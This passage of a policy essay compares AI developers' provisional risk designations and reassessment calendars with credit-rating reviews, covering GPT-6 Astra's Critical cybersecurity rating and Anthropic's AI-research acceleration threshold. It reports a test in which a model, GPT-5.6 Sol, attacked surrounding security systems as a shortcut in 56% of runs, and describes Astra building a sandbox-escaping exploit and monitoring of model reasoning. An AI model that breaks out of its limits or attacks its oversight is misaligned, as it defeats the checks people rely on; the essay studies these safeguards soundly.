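- a rapid response to newly discovered jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its restrictions

A separate list of security measures included requiring more than one person to authorise access to the model's weights.

On May 14, eight days before the release, Anthropic also widened the list of attackers that ASL-3 security did not have to stop. The list had covered only highly sophisticated insiders working under the control of a state, and Anthropic extended it to sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders generally. Anthropic described this as a minor revision, and it may have been a sensible judgement about what any company can defend against. But a provisional designation protects people only as well as the safeguards it triggers, and the company that had to meet this standard could change it shortly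 before applying it.

OpenAI took a similar approach to biology. In June 2025, as its models approached High, it set out how it would strengthen safeguards, expand testing and work with outside experts. The following month it released ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and use other software for its users, and treated it as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it activated the safeguards for High.

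OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, with the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. It again did so because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. OpenAI says it has strengthened its cybersecurity safeguards with every launch since then.

OpenAI applies the same safeguards and customer restrictions to a model it treats as High as to one it has found to be High. "Treated as" means that OpenAI has not determined whether the model has High capability.

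### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind sets the alert thresholds in its early-warning tests below its critical capability levels. This gives the company time to test more carefully and prepare safeguards, because a model that reaches an alert threshold may still be well short of the critical level, though the next version could reach it. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for one of the cybersecurity levels. Google DeepMind judged that the model had not reached the critical level but that versions arriving within months might, and it sped up its work on safeguards.

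An alert threshold has to be far enough below the danger threshold to allow for both progress and test error. In the earlier example, ability rose by 3.5 points a quarter and test error had a standard deviation of 3 points. Suppose a developer wants a 95% chance that a test one quarter before ability reaches the danger threshold will set off the alert. At that point, true ability will be 3.5 points below the danger threshold, and 95% of tests will score no more than 4.9 points below true ability. The alert threshold should therefore be 8.4 points below the danger threshold.

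At that distance, the alert would often come much earlier than necessary. Ability would reach the alert threshold about seven months before the danger threshold, and chance could set off the alert even sooner. Early alerts are acceptable if they only lead to more testing and preparation, but they would be expensive if each one brought the full safeguards of the higher level.

Alert thresholds work best when the trend is steady. If a model jumps past both the alert threshold and the critical level in one generation, its developer gets no warning. GPT-6 Astra's cybersecurity results came close to that.

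### Astra's path from "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI had never rated a model Critical in cybersecurity before Astra. A model meets the definition if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also meets the definition if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a broad goal.

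On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It relied partly on expert opinion and published no scores. The company isolated the model, paused some work on it, restricted its access to networks and tools, strengthened the encryption of its weights, and set up monitoring of its reasoning that could trigger a response to interrupt dangerous work. It also planned to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model, and to recommend security controls to outside testers who ran its riskier evaluations. OpenAI did not say when it would decide, or what result would show that Astra was below Critical.

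ExploitBench, one of the tests that followed, measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Astra scored 100%, but the flaws were already public, and OpenAI was concerned that they might have been in Astra's training data.

OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. These flaws had become public more recently, between June and August 2026. Astra still gained the ability to run its own code on the target much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it used far less text. During the test it also discovered two flaws that nobody had reported and used them in an attack. Astra could not have remembered those two flaws, so they are better evidence than its perfect score on the original test.

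Neither version tests the definition of Critical directly, since both start with flaws that someone else has found. OpenAI also had experts watch the model attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, Astra built a complete attack that began when someone opened a web page file. The attack escaped the sandbox, the sealed-off area where browsers run web pages, and ran commands on the computer itself. In the operating system, Astra combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user account to full control.

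OpenAI confirmed on September 1 that Astra was Critical. The results clearly support that rating, although the definition requires success against "many" well-protected systems and the announcement describes expert-led attacks on one browser and one operating system. The announcement also gives no overall score that Astra had to reach, and OpenAI made a judgement from several kinds of evidence. A stricter reader of the definition might have asked for more targets, but because the gap between Astra and Sol was so large, waiting for those results would probably have meant raising the rating late.

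The provisional stage made the model safer and also improved the testing. OpenAI could spend weeks replacing a doubtful test because Astra was already under stricter controls. Under the old controls, OpenAI would have had to choose between a quick result and a reliable one.

OpenAI released Astra on September 3 but initially limited its most advanced cybersecurity uses to a small group of testers, with plans to extend them to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, up from 59% for Sol. Because Astra did not refuse the other 8.5%, OpenAI also relied on filters, account checks and monitoring.

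Astra could also cause harm without any malicious user. OpenAI tested for this by giving models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and leaving the surrounding security systems open to attack as a shortcut. Without its normal safeguards, Sol attacked those systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. For the release, OpenAI extended its internal monitoring for unauthorised actions to all outside use of Astra with tools, even though this takes considerable computing power.

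OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical and, in the same post, judged the new safeguards good enough for release. The assessment and the safeguards may have been finished at the same time. But a developer can also delay confirming a level until it has the required safeguards, to avoid admitting that it has a model it can't yet release. Outsiders can't tell which happened from the dates alone. The delay would do less harm in a case like Astra's, where the stricter development controls were already in place, than in one where the developer was waiting to apply them.

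### Comparing the designs

| Signal | What it brings | Time limit | Who can end it | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's review for downgrade | A public warning | About 90 days | A separate committee at Moody's | About 61% ended in a downgrade |
| Anthropic's ASL-3 for Opus 4 | All ASL-3 protections | None announced | Anthropic | No public finding that the model was below the threshold |
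| OpenAI's "treated as High" in biology | All safeguards for High | None announced | OpenAI | Still provisional for Astra in September 2026 |
| Google DeepMind's alert thresholds | More testing and faster preparation | None fixed | Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro set off an alert but stayed below the critical level |
| OpenAI's "cannot rule out" Critical for Astra | Stricter controls on development | None announced | OpenAI | Confirmed after 25 days |

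The AI designations go further than a watchlist. Moody's warns people and leaves them to respond, while Anthropic and OpenAI applied protections before they had reached a final decision. Applying protections first is right when raising a rating too late does much more harm than raising it unnecessarily.

AI developers' provisional designations have weaker rules for ending than credit rating reviews do. A review at Moody's has a target length and ends with a decision by a second committee. The AI developers announced no time limits, and the company that pays for the safeguards also decides whether the model still needs them. Anthropic has moved a little towards outside review. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its public mission, has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report and has had to approve the reviewers. The reviewers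 can question Anthropic's judgement but can't overrule it.

It is hard to find a case where a developer concluded that a provisionally designated model was below the threshold after all and removed the safeguards. OpenAI's announcements about Astra and Anthropic's policy log mention none, though a company might not record such a case in either place. By contrast, about two in five of Moody's reviews for downgrade end without a downgrade.

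A developer that acts on a low probability of danger should expect more false alarms than Moody's has. If it designates every model with at least a 5% chance of being dangerous, about 19 out of 20 of the models that barely qualify will be safe. Such a developer needs a way to clear models more than a credit-rating agency needs a way to clear borrowers.

### How a provisional designation becomes permanent

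A provisional designation can become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. The developer can keep it without new evidence but needs strong evidence to end it, since a low score may only reflect weak elicitation. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that a different threshold was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence, and that doing so required more subjective judgements than the company would like. It responded by writing a report on sabotage risks, as a routine precaution, for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold.

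Safeguards are expensive to build but cost less to maintain, so the developer also has less incentive to resolve the question once they are running. A study that might clear the model costs money too, and if it succeeds, the developer has to defend removing protections from a model it once described as possibly dangerous. People will remember that decision if something later goes wrong. Few will blame the developer for keeping unnecessary safeguards, except perhaps customers whose legitimate work they block.

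Suppose a developer gives a model a provisional designation when its ability is 5 points below the threshold. If the developer's models improve by 14 points a year, the rate at which the best score on Epoch AI's index has been rising, its newest model will reach the threshold a little over four months later. A study with human participants could easily take longer than that. By the time it showed that the first model was safe, the developer would be selling a successor that had reached the threshold, and would have no reason to lower the designation.

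For the most advanced models, a permanent designation is often roughly correct, even if it was first applied early. This may largely explain why so few cases have been cleared. A permanent designation is harder to justify for small or deliberately limited models that stay well below the frontier. A developer that extends the designation to them without testing will restrict useful work for little benefit. By releasing Sonnet 4 under the lower tier, Anthropic showed that a developer can make this distinction from the start.

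OpenAI's wording has stayed provisional in biology but become firmer in cybersecurity. In September 2026, it still described Astra as "precautionarily treated as High" in biology, about 14 months after it first treated a model that way. In cybersecurity, it described a model as "treated as High" in February 2026, but by August it wrote that earlier models, including Sol, had been "assessed at the High (rather than Critical) threshold". The models certainly became stronger in between, and the evidence may well have too. But OpenAI did not state in the later announcement that the level had started as a precaution, or when the company had become sure.

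This matters even if the safeguards are the same either way, because outsiders need to know how often a developer's warnings turn out to be right. Credit-rating agencies neglected to check theirs for years. Moody's admitted in 2002 that it had never systematically compared its outlooks with later rating changes, and Hamilton's data for the years up to 2003 had to be collected by hand from old press releases. Until that data existed, nobody could say that a review was equivalent to two rating notches and an outlook to one. Nobody can yet make a similar estimate for "cannot rule out", partly because developers have publicly settled so few cases.

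A deadline would help if it forced a decision rather than ending the safeguards automatically. Moody's confirms the old rating if its review finds nothing wrong, which is reasonable when a false downgrade can damage a healthy company. An AI developer that reaches its deadline without an answer should keep the safeguards and explain why the question is still open. It could also say at the start which result would clear the model, and ask people who did not make the original designation to judge whether the model has met that standard. For Astra in biology, OpenAI would give a date for the laboratory studies that it says might change its conclusion, and state in advance how little the model would have to help participants to be treated as below High.

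## Reassessing with every model or on a calendar

A deadline for settling a provisional designation helps only with models that somebody already suspects. For other models, the developer first has to decide when to reassess risk. It can do so with each release, at fixed intervals, or when something casts doubt on the last assessment. Anthropic relies mainly on fixed intervals for its overall judgement of risk and OpenAI relies mainly on releases, though each also makes some use of the other's method.

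### Deciding to look and deciding to change

When a rating stays the same for a year, the rating agency may have checked it and found nothing to change, or it may not have checked. El-Shagi and von Schweinitz (2017), in *Why they keep missing*, separated these possibilities for sovereign ratings (ratings of governments). Their statistical model first estimates whether an agency decides to reassess a country and then what rating it gives. They call the agencies' behaviour rational inattention, because reassessing a country takes effort and information, so an agency can reasonably wait a while even though the country's finances may be changing.

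The two-stage model explained rating decisions significantly better than a single-stage model. Many factors besides a country's economic condition affected when agencies reviewed its rating, and developed countries got preferential treatment. In the published version, El-Shagi and von Schweinitz (2022) add that the three big agencies respond similarly to economic conditions but differently to other factors, such as strategic considerations.

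Suppose a credit rating agency changes 5% of its country ratings each month. It might check every country and find that 5% need a change, or check a tenth of them and find that half do. Both approaches produce the same number of changes, but the second leads to much longer delays. If a country has only a 10% chance of being checked in any month, the agency will take about ten months on average to check it after its finances worsen. Smoothing, hysteresis and the other rules for changing a level can't shorten that delay, because they apply only once there is a new result.

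Credit rating agencies can also save effort by watching each other. Gomes (2015), *Do credit rating agencies piggyback?*, found that how likely an agency is to change a sovereign rating depends on how far that rating is from its competitors', even after accounting for information that all the agencies share. Using competitors' ratings can make an agency's own rating more precise while reducing the monitoring it has to do. An AI developer could sensibly retest its model when a competitor reports a warning about a similar one. Skipping a test because a competitor's result was reassuring would be much riskier, since one weak test could then keep several companies' risk levels too low.

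### Anthropic's timetable

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, required it to run a full set of tests at least every three months and whenever "effective compute" had grown fourfold. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for how efficient the training methods are. If a developer uses three times as much computing power and its methods become three times as efficient, effective compute grows ninefold.

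The policy also called for a safety buffer equivalent to a sixfold increase. Because this was larger than the fourfold increase that triggered new tests, a model that had just passed should not have been followed by one over the threshold before the next tests. Anthropic later acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one field to establish this buffer, and that its methods could not predict the buffer with confidence.

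In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline. It said the extra days had let its teams improve their elicitation. Even so, some tests had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought these gaps were unlikely to have hidden much of the models' ability, but it extended the testing interval to six months to avoid rushed work. According to its policy's change log, the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over more thorough testing and better methods.

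The missing techniques matter much more than the three-day delay, because four poorly elicited tests a year can all underestimate capabilities for the same reason. However, a longer interval gives models more time to improve between tests. At 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, the best models gain 3.5 points in three months and 7 in six. Anthropic also had an interest in the change, since it was relaxing a deadline it had just missed.

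Since February 2026, Anthropic has had to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and its policy is not to publish one with each new model. Each report covers all the company's public models, as well as internal models that could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier reports described. These internal models include any that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

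Between reports, two events require an off-cycle update, which analyses the risks of a single model:

- Anthropic publicly releases a model that it determines is "significantly more capable" than all models for which it has publicly analysed risks from chemical and biological weapons, high-stakes misalignment or automated research.
- Anthropic determines that a model in internal use could pose risks from high-stakes misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of all models for which it has publicly analysed such risks. It then has 30 days to publish.

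High-stakes misalignment here means that an AI system with access to sensitive assets might carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely. The 30 days start when Anthropic reaches its conclusion, which could be well after its staff begin using the model. The policy doesn't limit how long Anthropic may take to reach that conclusion.

The next Risk Report must also discuss whether any decisions to start using such models internally between reports still seem reasonable. This gives Anthropic a reason to make those decisions carefully, although it may have been using the model for months by the time the report comes out.

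### OpenAI's releases and six-monthly checks

OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would continue to publish its findings with each frontier release. It said advances in reasoning were letting it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it had built automated tests that could keep up. Experts would still carry out slower investigations to check that these tests measured the right things.

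OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* adds checks after release. OpenAI wrote it to meet the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53). OpenAI documents its risk assessment of each covered model in a Model Report, known as a transparency report under SB 53.

For models subject to the EU AI Act, OpenAI says it will update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for accepting the model's risk no longer holds. It might have such grounds if, for example, further training made the model more capable, OpenAI connected the model to its own systems in a riskier way, or a serious incident occurred.

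Even if nothing like this happens, OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary in any of three cases:

- the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month
- the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the Code of Practice

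The first exception is reasonable if OpenAI has checked that nothing has changed, but it could become circular if the company skips new tests because it assumes so. A model can gain ability after release without further training, as Claude Opus 5 did with Strands Agents' harness. OpenAI says it may run lighter tests when it updates a model or has reason to think the risk has changed. These could detect a gain like that, but they are optional.

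The second exception avoids work that would soon be obsolete. But launches are sometimes delayed, and the framework sets no new date for the old model's update when that happens.

Both laws also affect how often OpenAI reviews its framework. It does so at least once every 12 months, taking into account new capabilities, incidents elsewhere in the industry and changes in the law. It publishes any material changes, and its reasons for them, within 30 days.

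### The EU calendar for government ratings

EU law fixes the dates on which credit-rating agencies may publish many sovereign ratings. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 462/2013* (2013) says the sovereign debt crisis showed the need to review the timing of such ratings. According to EuropaWire's *Deal on stricter EU rules for sovereign debt ratings* (2012), some members of the European Parliament thought badly timed ratings could make a crisis worse, and the Parliament's negotiators wanted to stop ratings from arriving "out of the blue".

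*Article 8a sovereign ratings*, from the EU's financial markets regulator, ESMA, reproduces the resulting rule. At the end of each December, an agency must publish a calendar for the next 12 months. It must set dates for solicited ratings and at most three dates for unsolicited ones, which the government didn't request. Every date must be a Friday, and ESMA (2023) says agencies should wait until EU markets have closed to avoid disrupting trading. Scope Ratings (2025) notes that agencies must also review each sovereign rating at least every six months.

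The law therefore sets a minimum frequency for reviews and, for unsolicited ratings, a maximum frequency for publication. An agency may monitor a country every day, but it normally has to wait until the next set date to publish its conclusion. If the three dates are evenly spaced, the wait is up to four months and averages two.

Agencies can depart from the calendar when other legal duties require it, such as publishing ratings promptly and using all relevant information. ESMA's *Deviations from the sovereign ratings calendar* (2023) explains that they don't need permission but must give detailed reasons, and that departures should not be routine. An agency may also let a scheduled date pass without publishing or explaining anything, so outsiders can't tell whether it reached a decision.

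S&P used this flexibility for France, lowering the country's rating to A+ on Friday, October 17, 2025, according to its report on a French social security agency, *Agence Centrale des Organismes de Securite Sociale (ACOSS)* (2025). Oninvest's *French bond yields rose after an unscheduled downgrade by S&P* reported that the interest rate on ten-year government bonds immediately rose by only 0.03 percentage points, to 3.39%, though investors may already have expected a downgrade.

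A new assessment can also change the warning attached to a rating without changing the rating itself. Fitch reviewed France in August 2026 and on October 30 lowered the country's outlook from stable to negative, but kept the rating at A+. Morningstar's *Fitch Lowers France's Outlook to Negative From Stable* (2026) reports that Fitch cited weaker growth, higher borrowing costs and a wider deficit since the August review.

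Protecting markets from surprises is a weak reason to delay news about a dangerous AI model. But a calendar also limits a rater's freedom to choose a convenient moment. AI developers rate their own products, so they have more reason than a credit-rating agency to put off an awkward assessment. They would do well to copy the minimum frequency and the duty to explain departures from the calendar, but not the limit on how often a rater can publish.

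### Reports that are old on the day they appear

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covers its models only up to July 15, so it was at least 17 days out of date when it appeared. A policy change in July had allowed a gap of up to 30 days. Anthropic said it wanted reports to be thorough and to stay useful for several months, which would be easier if staff didn't have to include very recent changes at short notice.

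The gap matters more as the report ages. If Anthropic publishes a report 30 days after its coverage date and the next one six months later, readers will be relying on seven-month-old information by the time the next one appears. At 14 points a year, the best models would have gained about 8 points by then. With a new report every three months, the gain would be less than 5 points.

Off-cycle updates and the test results published with each new model fill part of the gap. But the overall risk also depends on how well safeguards are working and how the company uses all its models together. Anthropic could address this with little extra work by stating at each release whether the last report's overall conclusion still holds.

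### Tests that have to finish before a launch

Testing each new model avoids this problem but ties the work to a launch date. If Anthropic's staff felt rushed by a deadline that existed only for safety, a launch that customers are waiting for will probably put more pressure on testers.

A developer that releases seven models a year has about seven and a half weeks between launches. That is enough time for a METR evaluation but probably not for a laboratory study with human participants. The developer will therefore depend on quick automated tests for most releases. OpenAI's combination of automated tests and slower expert work is sensible, as long as a slow study can change a model's level after launch.

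Release is also too late to start dealing with some risks. OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra under stricter controls almost four weeks before launch, and Anthropic's 30-day rule for internal models addresses the same problem.

### How small steps add up

Anthropic's first trigger depends on whether a new model is "significantly more capable", but the policy puts no number on this. The new model is compared with every model whose risks the company has publicly analysed, including in system cards. As Anthropic publishes more of these analyses, the baseline can rise with each model.

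Suppose a developer's last full report covered a model that scored 150, and the danger threshold is 160. The developer releases seven models a year, each scoring 2 points higher than the last, which adds up to 14 points a year. It publishes a short risk analysis with each model and considers a gain of 5 points significant.

| Release | Months since the full report | Score | Gain over the previous model | Gain since the full report |
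|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 152 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 154 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 156 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 6.9 | 158 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 8.6 | 160 | 2 | 10 |

If the developer compares each model with the previous one, no release triggers an off-cycle update, even though the fifth reaches the danger threshold. If it compares each model with the one in the full report, the third release triggers an update more than three months before the fifth reaches the threshold. A single release that gained 10 points would trigger an update under either rule.

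Anthropic's calendar limits this problem because a new Risk Report is due within six months even if no trigger is met. In the example, that report would come between the third and fourth releases. A developer that relied only on the trigger would have no such limit. The short analyses also provide some protection, since a worrying result in any of them could prompt a closer look.

Test error makes small steps even harder to judge. If each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of 3 × √2, or about 4.2 points. A model that is really 2 points better than its predecessor would then score no higher about 32% of the time, compared with less than 1% for a model that is 10 points better. Error would also make a 2-point gain look like 5 points or more about 24% of the time. Such a score might trigger an update by luck,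 but staff could easily dismiss it as noise.

Measuring from the last full assessment solves most of the problem. A fourfold increase in effective compute since the last tests, for example, counts the same whether it comes from one new model or several. If each new model uses 1.5 times as much as the one before, the third uses 3.4 times as much as the last model tested and the fourth uses 5.1 times as much, so the fourth needs full tests. Effective compute misses many improvements made after the main training run, which is why Anthropic combined the fourfold threshold with a time limit. OpenAI's six-monthly check also measures from the last update, but only for changes to the same model.

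The size of the trigger should depend on how close the last fully assessed model was to the threshold. A trigger of 5 points works if that model scored 150, but if it scored 155, a new model could reach the threshold of 160 before another assessment was required. A developer could instead reassess after a gain of half the remaining distance. Starting from 150, the trigger would be 5 points, and the third release in the example would meet it. That release scores 156, which is 4 points below the threshold, so the next trigger would be 2 points and the developer would have to fully assess the next model.

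## Anthropic's AI research threshold in 2026, a test of late recognition

In 2026 Anthropic had to judge whether many small improvements had together doubled the speed at which its models were improving. In August it said publicly that the speed-up was still less than twofold. In November it decided that it had reached its threshold. Between those announcements, METR spent eleven weeks studying the company's internal data, so outsiders know more about this decision than about most changes in an AI risk level.

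Anthropic watches for a doubling because AI that does research could upset the balance of power between countries, or people could lose control of it if it had dangerous goals of its own. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) singles out research on AI itself because faster progress there could bring many other dangers sooner.

### What counts as a doubling

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the two ways to reach the threshold under Anthropic's policy. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also reaches the threshold if it observes or expects as much overall progress in one year as two years would have brought at the earlier rate. For this second route, it must be plausible that AI doing research, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of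 the increase, and the trend must seem likely to bring even faster progress if it continues.

In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that the policy measures the progress of the models rather than the productivity of the researchers. Readers had noticed that the February wording could mean either.

The difference is large, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but was writing personally. Models improve because developers use more computing power for training and find better methods. If each normally contributes half of the progress and only the methods speed up, they have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If those two matter equally and the computing power stays the same, improving methods three times as fast takes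 nine times as much work. Cotra estimates that doubling total progress takes four to nine times as much work, rising to perhaps ten as researchers use up the easier ideas.

On the same assumptions, a company that doubled its researchers' productivity would improve its methods about 1.4 times as fast, and its total progress would be only 1.2 times as fast. It could therefore still be far below the threshold.

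### The February report and METR's objections

On February 10, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached an earlier threshold, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult". According to that month's Risk Report, Opus 4.6 scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in one set of internal research tests. On another set it scored 0.613, and Anthropic had planned to rule out entry-level research ability only for scores below 0.6.

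Anthropic therefore relied heavily on a survey of 16 technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether better tools were more than 50% likely to let the model replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and nobody said yes. Staff thought the model couldn't manage a vague, week-long task by itself. Their median estimate of the productivity gain from using it was 100%, which by the arithmetic above is much less than the threshold requires. Anthropic also tracked the pace of progress directly and thought it had been fairly steady for about a year, but had low confidence in this.

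METR reviewed the report in May and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected that the survey was too small and that earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. More fundamentally, Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a lot before it could fully automate it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this partly on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

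A larger survey with the same question would still have given poor warning. If every employee had put the chance at 40%, all would have answered no, even though a cautious developer should act at a far lower probability. METR recommended offering more finely graded answers.

In November 2025, Hjalmar Wijk of METR had already pointed out that all of Anthropic's tests in this area were close to saturation, in a thread quoted by the LessWrong user wunan. Wijk saw very little evidence against a dramatic acceleration soon.

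Readers have also disagreed about what Anthropic's risk level was in February. Anthropic wrote "very low" in its summary table and in its overall assessment of automated research, but "low" in two other passages on the same risk. In August it used "low". ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) described this as staying at "low", although it was a rise from the "very low" in February's summary table and overall assessment. A developer that uses everyday words as risk levels has to use them consistently so that readers can tell whether a change in wording reflects a change in judgement.

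### What the public and private reports said in August

By summer there were other signs of a speed-up. In June, two Anthropic authors wrote that Claude was producing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase (Fortune, 2026) and that engineers were shipping about eight times as much code as before 2025. They warned that AI able to build its own successors might arrive sooner than expected. In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, calculated that coding agents had at least doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, if the extra code was as good as the old. The estimate did not establish whether overall progress had doubled.

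Anthropic published its second Risk Report on August 14, covering the period up to July 15. It rated the risk from automated research as low and judged that the threshold had not been reached. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic added that "we are less confident in this assessment" because its best internal tests had saturated. The August *Risk Report* (2026) also describes how the threshold had changed since February, so the February and August judgements are not strictly comparable.

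Anthropic publicly put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". Zinner reports that Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speed-up in 2025, but thought AI had since become a key reason the faster pace continued.

The private version was less reassuring. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was accurate, but it would also have been accurate for a factor of 1.1.

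Mowshowitz pointed out at the time in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an external review of the August report but had not. The private wording became public because METR was examining the company's research under a separate arrangement.

### How METR measured the speed-up

METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for about a year, starting with its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In 2026 it reviewed a report on sabotage by Opus 4.6 in March and the section on automated research in May. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes then examined another part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which they called relatively lightweight. They had only Anthropic's internal report to work from, and the company could have vetoed publication,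 though it redacted nothing.

For automated research, METR had much better access. It had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the project from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so.

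METR published two documents on November 5. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

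The other document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimates the pace three months later. The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes models the company never released. METR dated these models by when most employees could use them, so it could see progress that had not yet reached the public.

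| Estimate | Pace since October 2025 compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement for October 2026 | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 95% interval covers only the error in each model's score. Changing the assumption about how the difficulty of test tasks is distributed gives a wider range of 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa notes that most of those versions fit the data about equally well. Progress at Anthropic may also have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would make the later increase look bigger. But the newest unreleased models made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump.

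METR's overall judgement also rests on evidence that it couldn't publish. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers speed up. Readers therefore have to trust METR more than usual. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but no other payment. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague reviewed that person's work. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, which makes it less likely that METR misread the redacted evidence.

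AI's share of the speed-up is even less certain. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

This affects whether Anthropic had reached its threshold, because the policy compares the current pace with two baselines: the fastest sustained progress Anthropic has seen without much help from AI, and the pace it would expect now without that help. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be 1.2 times the old pace, so the actual pace is only 1.67 times the second baseline. To double that baseline with AI still accounting for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have to improve its models at about 2.7 times the old pace, which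 is near the top of the range METR considered possible.

Cotra read METR's public assessment alongside the policy and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Someone who gave more weight to the second baseline could reasonably disagree.

### The securities filings

Anthropic announced its change of mind in documents for investors. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and US law required it to describe the risks. Zinner compared three versions of the same passage:

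- On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- On November 2, it added that this had already happened in the past. It also wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- On November 10, it wrote that it had met the threshold, judging by its overall pace and the abilities it expected future models to have. It also removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

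Two days later, Zinner could find no separate announcement of the change in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anyone who followed the company's safety pages but not its share sale could easily have missed it.

The share sale may also have made Anthropic more forthcoming. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 17, offers 825 million shares at an expected $70 to $78 each, or about $60 billion in total. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, so Anthropic had a strong reason to disclose a change that was likely but not certain.

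On November 9, the day before the decisive filing, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. It did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". This is compatible with the filing, because the card covers one model and the filing covers the company's expected pace. But a reader who looked only at the model's rating would have missed the news about pace, which was more important.

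### Was this a late raise?

METR thought Anthropic might have crossed the threshold by July 15. Anthropic reached its decision 118 days after that date. The policy in force in August counted expected as well as observed progress. Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2, and its models were improving and helping to build their successors, so it had good reason to expect to reach 2 soon.

The measurements were also inconclusive in November. METR's main interval still started at 1.5, and Anthropic said it had relied on expectations rather than observations of current models. The same reasoning would have supported the same decision in August, unless Anthropic's forecasts changed a lot between August and November. Outsiders can't check whether they did, because the forecasts are among the redacted evidence.

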